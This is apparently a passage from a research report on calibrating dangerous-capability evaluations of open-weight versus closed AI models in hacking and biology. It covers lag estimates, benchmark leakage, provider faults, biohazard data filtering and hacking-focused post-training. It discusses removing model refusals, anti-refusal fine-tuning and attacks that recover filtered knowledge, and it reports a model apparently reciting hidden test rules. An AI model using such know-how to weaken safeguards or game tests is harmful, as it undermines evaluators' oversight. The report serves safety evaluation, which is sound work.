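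GLM-5.2's lag was also shorter on small technical tasks than on the long network attack. This may be because open models trail closed ones less in security knowledge than in carrying out long plans. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss's failures pointed to the same weakness. If so, hacking has no single transfer offset, and evaluators should fit exploit development and network attacks separately.

A later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fits the pattern less well. It came out in October 2026, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. A match there means a lag of only four or five months on long attacks. The networks had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. For example, every machine in the network called Doing Life had live antivirus software (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude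 Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for Kimi and about 3 to 56 per cent for Mythos 5, so the two models could be equal, or either could be much better. Average progress through the attacks gives more information than the number of completed runs, but an offset of 0.2 logits would be very hard to detect even with that measure.

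### Why the lags disagree

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models fall below a shared curve. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average general lag at four months, or eight index points, for January to May 2026. Barry's hacking lag of six to seven months is two to three months longer. The formula converts this difference to an offset of 0.2 to 0.3 logits in favour of closed models, while CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give an offset of about 0.2 logits in favour of open models.

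| Open models | General lag | Hacking lag | Open models' place relative to a shared curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of 2025 | 3 months (Epoch AI) | 6–10 months (AISI) | Below |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI) | Slightly above |
| Leading models of early 2026; GLM-5.3 for hacking | 4 months (Edwards and Emberson) | 6–7 months (Barry) | Below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 3 months (Raschka) | 4–5 months (UK AISI) | Slightly below |

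GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are the only models with both lags measured, and only GLM-5.2's were measured by the same organisation. Epoch AI's pair combines an average general lag over several models with a hacking result for one later model, GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3's own general lag was six months, it would lie on the shared curve after all. The first row has a similar problem, because AISI and Epoch AI may have studied different open models.

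Measuring the lag in months is also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, has an index of 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 had an index of 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had 153.5 in November. Closed models therefore reached Kimi K2.6's level between August and November, which puts its lag at five to eight months. Its index is uncertain too, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

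Lags on a single index also vary a lot over time. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. A difference of two or three months between a general lag and a hacking lag is therefore weak evidence of an offset.

Harmless skills can have longer lags too. Epoch AI's overview of open-weight models gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, much the same as for hacking. Any single skill can have a longer or shorter lag than the average of many. To show that hacking is different, evaluators would have to compare its lag with those of many harmless skills.

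### The choice of general benchmarks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and three closed models on the same benchmarks, so we can compare their scores without using release dates. The table below shows each closed model's average lead over GLM-5.2, with scores converted to logits. Each average covers two benchmarks.

| Closed model | Hacking | Software | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
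| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The gaps between open and closed models are about as large in hacking as in software, and much larger than in science. Every model scored at least 95 per cent on the three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks are almost useless for measuring a gap in mathematics.

On an index of mainly science questions, GLM-5.2 would appear nearly equal to Opus 4.8, so its hacking score would look far lower than expected. On an index of software tasks, GLM-5.2 would be well behind Opus 4.8, and its hacking score would be about as expected. Disagreement over whether open models fall below the curve may therefore come partly from which benchmarks make up the index on the horizontal axis.

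This supports the earlier suggestion to use an index of programming and agent tasks when the dangerous capability being tested is hacking. The evidence is thin, though. Benchmarks have different slopes, so a logit on one isn't equivalent to a logit on another. The gap also varies between individual benchmarks, even within the same field. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 1.6 logits on one software benchmark and 0.3 on the other. Every comparison uses GLM-5.2 as the open model, so an unusual strength or weakness in it would affect every row.

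### How lightly the evaluators elicited the open models

| Evaluator | Open model | Set-up | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | No elicitation specific to the model | Repeated the refused tasks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Developer's recommended settings, standard agent software | Left refusal training in place |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | A small selection of tests | Did not prevent hacking attempts |
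| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Officially released version | None |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | As released, through an API | None |

None of these evaluators fine-tuned an open model for hacking, so none of the scores reflects strong elicitation. They also didn't remove the models' refusals, but that probably matters less because the models rarely refused.

CAISI was more careful than most about its test set-up. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai seems to use too, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics benchmarks it also used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Giving an open model this kind of help only on the general benchmarks can raise its general score without raising its hacking score, which makes its hacking look slightly weak for its general capability.

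Light elicitation doesn't invalidate the equal-lag test if the same simple set-up lowers open and closed models' hacking scores by the same number of logits, because the offset then stays the same. But GLM-5.3's first result in Japan shows that a set-up can work well for one model and severely lower another's score. Evaluators have also had more practice with the leading closed models, whose developers they often work with, so poorly matched set-ups probably affect open models more often. This would lengthen open models' measured hacking lag and make them appear to fall below the curve.

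The published lags also come from comparing open and closed models with ordinary set-ups, whereas the proposal relies on strongly elicited open models. If fine-tuning improves open models more than closed ones, perhaps because closed developers have already trained heavily on similar tasks, the lag under strong elicitation will be different. Measuring it would require fine-tuning both kinds of model and comparing them.

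### Biology

The government comparisons provide much less evidence about biology. AISI measured the lag only for hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI asked models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, in more detail. But CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, without checking accuracy. The closed models also had their system-level safeguards switched on. These results measure willingness to answer, so plotting them on a calibration curve would make the open model look more capable than it is.

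GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by much less in ordinary science than in software, and the Policy Lab's four-part index placed hazardous biology questions on the same axis as scientific knowledge. Open models may therefore trail closed ones by less on biology quizzes than on hacking. This may not hold for laboratory troubleshooting or biology tasks that need an agent.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study allows a more direct comparison, though with models from 2025. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss an index of 140.8 and o3 an index of 147.3. Using the slope from the worked example, that 6.5-point gap corresponds to about 0.65 logits, so gpt-oss should score about 34 per cent on a test where o3 scores 50 per cent. But on SecureBio's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and on professional hacking challenges it was only three percentage points behind.

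Both results put gpt-oss above a curve that passes through o3. The fine-tuning and the browser probably explain much of this in biology, since OpenAI gave o3 no comparable training for the study. DeepSeek R1-0528, which OpenAI didn't fine-tune, has an index of 142.2, slightly higher than that of gpt-oss, but scored three to five points lower on the same biology tests. The comparison is also uncertain because the gpt-oss index could plausibly be anywhere from 135 to 148 and describes the released model, not the fine-tuned one.

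A curve fitted to open models elicited as well as gpt-oss would therefore predict a higher biology score for o3 than OpenAI measured. OpenAI may not have brought out everything o3 could do, gpt-oss may have been unusually good at biology for its general capability, or its index may have understated that capability. To find out, someone would have to give o3 the same training as gpt-oss, and only OpenAI has o3's weights.

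## Public and private benchmarks: whether general scores are comparable

The comparisons so far rely on models' general scores being accurate. But open models compare better with closed models on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can find online and train on, than on private ones, whose makers withhold the questions. If public benchmarks overstate open models' general capability, those models are plotted too far to the right on the calibration curve.

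Researchers who compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

### How the researchers measured the lags

For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. This gave about 110 data points in total. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

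Each lag was dated by the open model's release. Dating it by the closed model's release would make recent lags look too short, because the only recent closed models with a known lag would be those that open models had matched quickly.

Few benchmarks test every leading model, so an untested model might have crossed a threshold earlier. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which data points to reject for this reason, then overruled it in several cases, each time accepting a point it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold has also often had a lucky run, an effect known as the winner's curse. If a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky run, which makes the measured lag too long.

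Some of the private benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed developers' services had received some of the ARC-AGI puzzle questions during testing. Both kinds of exposure favour closed models and lengthen open models' lag on private benchmarks. The eight private benchmarks also include two versions of each of these tests, so they provide fewer than eight independent results. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests were private, so open models may be weak at reasoning puzzles rather than at private tests.

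Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by roughly one point a month, so the four-month difference between the two lags corresponds to about four points. The worked example used the same amount of inflation, and correcting for it raised the expected score from 71 to 78 per cent. The actual inflation of ECI scores should be smaller, because the index includes private tests as well as public ones.

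The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag is four months, based on counting an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled fits. The lag is six months if the open model's index score itself must be higher, a rule closer to the threshold method. That would remove most of the difference between the general lag and the hacking lag of six to seven months, unless a stricter rule also lengthened the hacking lag.

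### GPQA Diamond and PortBench

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem to show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. In PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

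The two benchmarks test different skills, though, and GPQA Diamond barely distinguishes between models this strong. It has 198 questions, so each one is worth about half a percentage point. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, is a fairer comparison with PortBench. The table gives the closed models' leads in logits, calculated from CAISI's scores.

| Closed model and open model | Lead on SWE-bench Verified (public) | Lead on PortBench (private) |
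|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 over GLM-5.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview over GLM-5.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The lead is larger on the private benchmark in three of the four comparisons. But Opus 4.8, the model in the original contrast, leads by the same amount on both benchmarks, so at least part of that contrast comes from the gap between science and software described earlier.

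PortBench may also just spread all models further apart. One way to check is to compare an open model with a closed one that has similar public scores. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) included GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 41% |
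| Hacking challenges (public) | 32% | 32% |

The open model stayed slightly ahead on PortBench, where it should have fallen behind if leaked questions had inflated only its public scores. The two models also tied on hacking, as expected if open and closed models follow the same curve. This is only one pair of models, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Still, it suggests that some of the difference between public and private benchmark results depends on whether a model is among the largest, rather than on whether it is open or closed.

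The choice of benchmarks can matter more than whether they are private. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading closed models. On CAISI's nine tests it was about eight months behind, even though only two of those tests were held out. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. An evaluator who takes general scores from a developer's launch announcement could therefore misplace a model by several index points even if every score is accurate.

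### Leaked questions and familiar tasks

Some open models have certainly trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open base models on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. If it then reproduced another test question word for word, with the correct answer, they counted that question as leaked.

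ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96 per cent of one programming benchmark and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. It also recited 35 per cent of GPQA's main set, the larger collection that contains GPQA Diamond, while the other three models recited none of that set. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

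| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last after the correction for leaked questions. The correction penalizes models too heavily for these questions, since a model could have answered some of them anyway, but it misses questions that a model saw in training and did not recite. Models lose between 1.3 and 16.6 points, so no fixed deduction would suit all open models. Uneven leakage would shift a calibration curve and also add scatter around it.

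Finished models, which have had further training after the base stage, show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also re-ran 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark alongside versions with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 per cent on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. The altered tasks may be harder than the originals. The re-run also included no closed models, so it can't show whether open models depend more on familiarity with the tasks than closed models do.

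One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automated judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the older Kimi K3. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on nine of 63 and Kimi K3 on one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 63.3 per cent on this benchmark, mentioned earlier as a sign of better agent skills, may therefore be somewhat inflated.

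*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much a model's score changes when it has seen relevant facts in training. It uses new four-choice tasks that a model could answer only by guessing or by having seen a particular fact. Singh trained four copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, two for database tasks and two for Python tasks. Within each pair, each copy received the facts for a different half of the tasks. Seeing the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by nearly as much when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a public benchmark is not enough to remove the effect of exposure. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to real benchmarks, because Singh chose how often each fact appeared in training and skill could not help with these tasks.

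Closed models can also benefit from familiar tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated", and both CAISI's tests and the ECI include it. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, scored 39 per cent on an older coding benchmark and zero on DeepSWE, which was new at the time. DeepSWE is also harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

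DeepSWE's first results offer a rough test of whether the ECI overrates open models. A straight line fitted to six closed models' scores, in logits, against their ECI values predicts a score of about 31 per cent for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. It scored 24 per cent, a shortfall equivalent to about two ECI points. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the six closed models, scored 28 per cent when the line predicts about 50, so Kimi K2.6's shortfall is well within the closed models' scatter around the line.

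### Narrower ability

Open models might also do worse on private tests because they are less versatile. A smaller developer may have less varied training data and fewer business customers reporting where the model fails. Even without seeing the test questions, it could then concentrate on the kinds of task that benchmarks usually contain, and its model would do worse on unusual tasks.

Leakage and narrow training affect the curve differently. A memorised answer is not evidence of hacking ability, whereas a narrow coding skill is useful for some hacking. Evaluators could separate the two by writing new questions in the style of a familiar benchmark. A model that had memorised answers would do worse on them, while a narrowly trained model would keep its score and do worse only on unfamiliar kinds of task.

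A model that shows signs of test leakage can still be capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to recall hidden tests, but it also performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's newly built networks.

### Faults in how companies run open models

Most people use an open model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers. In Epoch AI's tests, the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in open models' scores. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond with the best of 15 providers and below 40 per cent with the worst. That gap overstates the usual difference between providers, because Epoch AI counted persistent service errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it avoids in its regular benchmarking. *Token Arena* (2026) found that scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 percentage points among 19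 services running gpt-oss-120b.

Artificial Analysis (2026) traced some of the differences to their causes by running the official weights itself and comparing commercial services with this reference copy. The GLM-5.2 services with the tightest output limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and they scored at most half as much as the reference copy on a set of difficult questions. Some companies also introduce bugs or compress the weights to save money (quantisation). Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy.

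These faults could lengthen the lag measured on private benchmarks in particular. Evaluators often send private questions to other providers rather than the model's developer, because the developer's service may offer weaker data protection. Epoch AI found that providers run new models noticeably worse than established ones, and evaluators most want to test new models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, so problems with outside providers can't explain the models' results on PortBench. It also reproduced the GPQA Diamond scores the developers reported for both models, and the score Z.ai reported on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, to check that its set-up and the compressed version of GLM-5.2 worked properly.

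Neither of those benchmarks requires a model to use tools, however, so evaluators should also reproduce at least one agent benchmark. Artificial Analysis found that gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on a tool-use test when run by some services, but 37 per cent when Artificial Analysis ran its own copy. In Japan, faulty settings ruined GLM-5.3's first result on ExploitBench, a long agent task.

Reproducing a score can't reveal whether the test leaked into the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same score again. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA scores mostly agree with its independent runs. This is good evidence that developers report their scores honestly, but it doesn't show whether their models were trained on the test questions.

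### How each error moves the curve

Only a difference in inflation between open and closed models matters. If training on familiar tests adds three index points to every model, all the points move right together and the expected score for the closed model stays the same. Other combinations do distort the prediction:

| Error in the open models' scores | Effect on the score expected of a closed model |
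|---|---|
| General scores inflated, hacking scores correct | Too low, so weak testing can look normal |
| Both inflated in proportion | Little or none |
| Hacking scores inflated by more than that | Too high, so good testing can look weak |
| General scores lowered by serving faults, hacking scores correct | Too high, so good testing can look weak |

The slope of the curve determines how much inflation in the hacking scores would offset inflation in the general scores. In the worked example, four points of general inflation would cancel out if the hacking scores were also 0.4 logits too high, for instance 50 per cent when the true figure was 40. This is plausible because both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks are public, and models may have trained on published solutions to old challenges. Evaluators who fine-tune a model on such solutions could inflate its hacking scores further.

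The case in the last row could easily happen. An evaluator might run the hacking tests carefully on in-house machines but take the general scores from a leaderboard that used a faulty provider. Running both kinds of test on the same copy of the model prevents this.

### The cost of using only private tests

An index built only from private tests would avoid most of the leakage, but it would cover far fewer models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro give PortBench scores for seven models, only two of them open. Two open models are too few to estimate an error, and even three would give a very wide prediction interval, because the multiplier t in the interval formula rises from 3.18 with five models to 12.7 with three.

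Outside evaluators also can't run a private test themselves. If they remove a model's refusals and want to know whether its general ability has dropped, they have to ask the test's owner to run the edited version. When the owner tests a closed model, the questions usually pass through the developer's servers, which makes the test a little less private each time.

New public tests are easier to use than private ones, but they may not stay new to models for long. Models' scores on DeepSWE were widely spread in May 2026, but by November two open models were scoring far better on its original tasks than on altered versions. Evaluators could keep changing what such tasks require, which takes less work than writing new ones, but they would have to check that the difficulty stayed the same.

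A workable compromise is to fit the curve with the broad index, use any available private scores to estimate how much that index overrates each open model, and then refit the curve with the corrected values. This correction usually raises the expected score, so it may turn a pass into a flag but will not normally do the reverse. A pass based only on public scores is therefore less reliable than a flag.

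## Case studies of models trained in unusual ways

Even when benchmark scores are accurate, the calibration curve relies on the assumption that a model's general capability largely determines its dangerous capabilities. Developers can weaken that link by removing a subject from the training data or by training a model heavily on it. In several recent cases, researchers can estimate how far the unusual training moved a model off the curve by comparing it with a similar model.

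### Halving the biology data

OpenAI limited what gpt-oss learned about biology. It removed hazardous material with a filter reused from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini scores about the same as gpt-oss on science questions and competition mathematics, but its biology data was not halved. If the halving mattered, o4-mini should be better at biology than gpt-oss.

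Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to score higher on the biology benchmarks, but gpt-oss did about as well. They conclude that reducing the biology data did not easily make gpt-oss safer, and that an attacker may not quickly gain much by training it on more biology documents. The filter used on gpt-oss's training data came from GPT-4o, so o4-mini's data may have been filtered the same way. If so, the comparison tests only the effect of halving the biology data.

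The residual is therefore close to zero, but not precisely known. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and on a test of that size chance alone could separate two equally good models by up to 13 percentage points. Near a score of 40 per cent, that gap is about 0.5 logits, more than twice the offset that cancelled the flag in the worked example.

The experiment is also a small test of transfer, because it gave an open-weight model and a closed one the same anti-refusal training. Only the closed model's developer could retrain it this way. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built both models, so they may be unusually similar.

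### Removing nearly all of it

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more training text in *Deep Ignorance* and got a different result. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design and amount of text. The models differed mainly in whether a filter had first removed documents on subjects close to biological weapons.

The filter searches each document for terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strict version discards any document with two or more of these terms. It removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main training run and 9 per cent from the final phase, which used more specialised text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents from the final phase and keeps about half of them.

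Filtering had no apparent effect on general benchmarks. On a hard version of the hazardous-biology test, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. This put them directly below the curve. The unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the standard four-option test, so falling to chance would lower its score there by only about 25 points. A more capable model would start with a higher score, which could fall further.

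The standard test can also hide such a loss. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, four points below the unfiltered model's score. A closed model could therefore do respectably on this test with very little knowledge of the subject. One of their two harder tests left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and evaluators who use a multiple-choice test to fit a curve should leave out such questions too.

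Fine-tuning was much less effective here than against the unlearning methods Che and colleagues tested. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. But each attack used only about 17 hours on two chips, far less compute than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss would buy, so a better-funded attacker might recover more.

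Supplying the missing information in the prompt is easier. The filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 new questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Combining such passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence in the study. A filtered model could therefore score far below the curve without a browser but close to it with one, so all the models on a curve need to be tested with the same access to documents.

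O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could filter its model's training data, then let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge. The model's score on a test without the database would be weak evidence of what those users could do.

The amount of data removed probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. If a fact appears in 200 documents, training on half of them still includes about 100 copies, whereas the strict filter might leave none. Ability tends to rise with the logarithm of the amount of training, so halving the data once should reduce ability only slightly.

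The tests differed too. O'Brien and colleagues measured recall of specific facts, while some of OpenAI's biology tests require a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depends more on reasoning and knowledge of ordinary biology. gpt-oss is also much larger than O'Brien's models, and large models may need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training otherwise identical models with 50, 90 and 99 per cent of the hazardous documents removed, then testing both recall and troubleshooting.

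Outsiders can't tell which of the two studies' models a particular closed model resembles. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The resulting offset in biology could range from zero to the loss of nearly all the relevant knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

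Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows initial training on general text. The launch post on Kimi's website describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

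Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choosing. The score for the older Kimi K3 comes from Constantin's report on the release.

| Model | Tasks solved | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | −0.71 |
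| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed (released) | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% | 2.25 |

Removing the data lowered the score by 0.8 logits, which corresponds to eight index points in the worked example. If the removal left general capability unchanged, this drop is also the filtered model's residual relative to the unfiltered version. The loss of 9.5 percentage points looks modest mainly because both versions score near the top of the scale.

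Without the hacking data, the rest of the training still raised the score by almost 2.2 logits. This supports the idea that general coding skill carries over to hacking, but the measured improvement in coding looks too small to explain the whole gain. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, the model improved only from 56 to 61 per cent, or about 0.2 logits. The same improvement in skill can raise scores on different benchmarks by different amounts, but a tenfold difference would be surprising. The removal may have missed some security material, or the extra training may have improved skills that matter more for exploits than for ordinary coding.

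Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore worse at hacking than it would have been without the removal, but probably better than Kimi K3's results would predict. Judging by Raschka's estimate of the general lag and UK AISI's hacking results, it lies close to the same curve as closed models.

The version that kept its hacking data would make a good test of elicitation. Moonshot could fine-tune the released model on hacking and check whether its score rises from 81 back to 90.5 per cent. Outsiders can fine-tune the released weights too, but they don't have the private benchmark or the other version.

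Maier reports that Moonshot's reason for the removal was to keep open weights from pushing the limit of hacking ability forward, and that the company places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If open developers remove abilities from their models to stay behind closed ones, the curve will partly reflect their release policies. An evaluator could mistake this effect for a natural difference between open and closed models.

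### More practice for the same base model

GLM-5.3 shows the effect of training a model towards hacking. It uses the same base as GLM-5.2, released less than eight weeks earlier, and Z.ai wrote in its announcement that "scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, many of them resembling long software jobs, and used AI agents to help build the workspaces. It also deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model practised hacking tasks in controlled environments.

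The table compares the result with three other models. Its general index comes from Artificial Analysis and combines nine sets of economically useful tasks.

| Model | General index | ExploitBench | In logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 24.4% | −1.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 32.2% | −0.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 61 | 76.5% | 1.18 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have the same general index, but GLM-5.3 scores 22 percentage points higher on ExploitBench. If Kimi K3 is typical for its level, GLM-5.3 has a residual of about +0.9 logits. On the same assumption, the rise in general capability accounts for only about 0.4 of the 1.3 logits that GLM-5.3 gained over its predecessor. GLM-5.3's score comes from Z.ai's own tests, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar gain of 1.4 logits with its corrected settings.

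The size of the residual depends on which questions make up the general index. GLM-5.3 scores 91.7 per cent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and CAISI measured 91.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. On an index made only of such questions, general capability would hardly have changed, so nearly all of the 1.3 logits would count as residual.

In June, an evaluator would have plotted GLM-5.2 at about 24 per cent. The same base model reached 54 per cent after more training, so the June score underestimated the model's potential by 1.3 logits. That is well over twice the half-logit error that let the suspicious developer pass in the worked example.

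However, such a long programme of practice probably taught the model new skills as well as bringing out hidden ones. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and without knowing what the training cost, we can't tell whether an attacker with a seven-figure budget could have matched it.

In OpenAI's experiment, training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, and none of the other methods added more than four points. Z.ai's much larger gain suggests that OpenAI's training was too narrow or that gpt-oss was too weak a starting point. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a similar effort would come within four points of a newer model's limit.

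Practice helped more with some kinds of hacking than with others. On CyberGym, where the model has to trigger a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where it has to turn a flaw into a working attack, it trailed both by at least a logit. The similar scores on CyberGym may mean little, because Epoch AI suspects the best models have essentially saturated that benchmark.

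### A closed model with nearly the same general index

GPT-5.6 Sol is only one index point above Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, yet on ExploitBench it scores 1.9 logits higher than Kimi K3 and 1.0 higher than GLM-5.3. If all models shared a steep curve relating general capability to ExploitBench scores, that could have explained the earlier gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, because the American models were also thought to be well ahead in general capability. A shared curve can't plausibly explain gaps this large over a single index point.

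Closed models may therefore follow a higher curve for exploit development than open-weight models, with an offset far larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 logits that the lags suggested.

The main alternative explanation is that the open models' general scores are inflated. Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the ExploitBench score rose by 0.19 logits per point on the general index. Even with a slope that steep, inflation could put the open models on the same curve as GPT-5.6 Sol only if GLM-5.3's index were four or five points too high and Kimi K3's about nine. An error of four or five points is conceivable, given how much better open models do on public benchmarks than on private ones, but an error of nine would be harder to believe.

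The comparison also includes only one closed model. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 Sol heavily on exploit development, as Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. In that case the difference would come from specialised training, and a closed model without it might perform much more like the open ones.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was early or off the curve

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI considers both models among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing.

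The best score on the general index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and the hacking index is scaled to advance at roughly the same pace. Seven months therefore corresponds to about eight points. Mythos Preview's residual is zero if it was also eight points ahead of trend in general capability, and +8 points if its general capability was on trend. In the second case, the slope from the worked example converts the residual to about 0.8 logits, and the interval of 3 to 13 months would give 0.4 to 1.5 logits.

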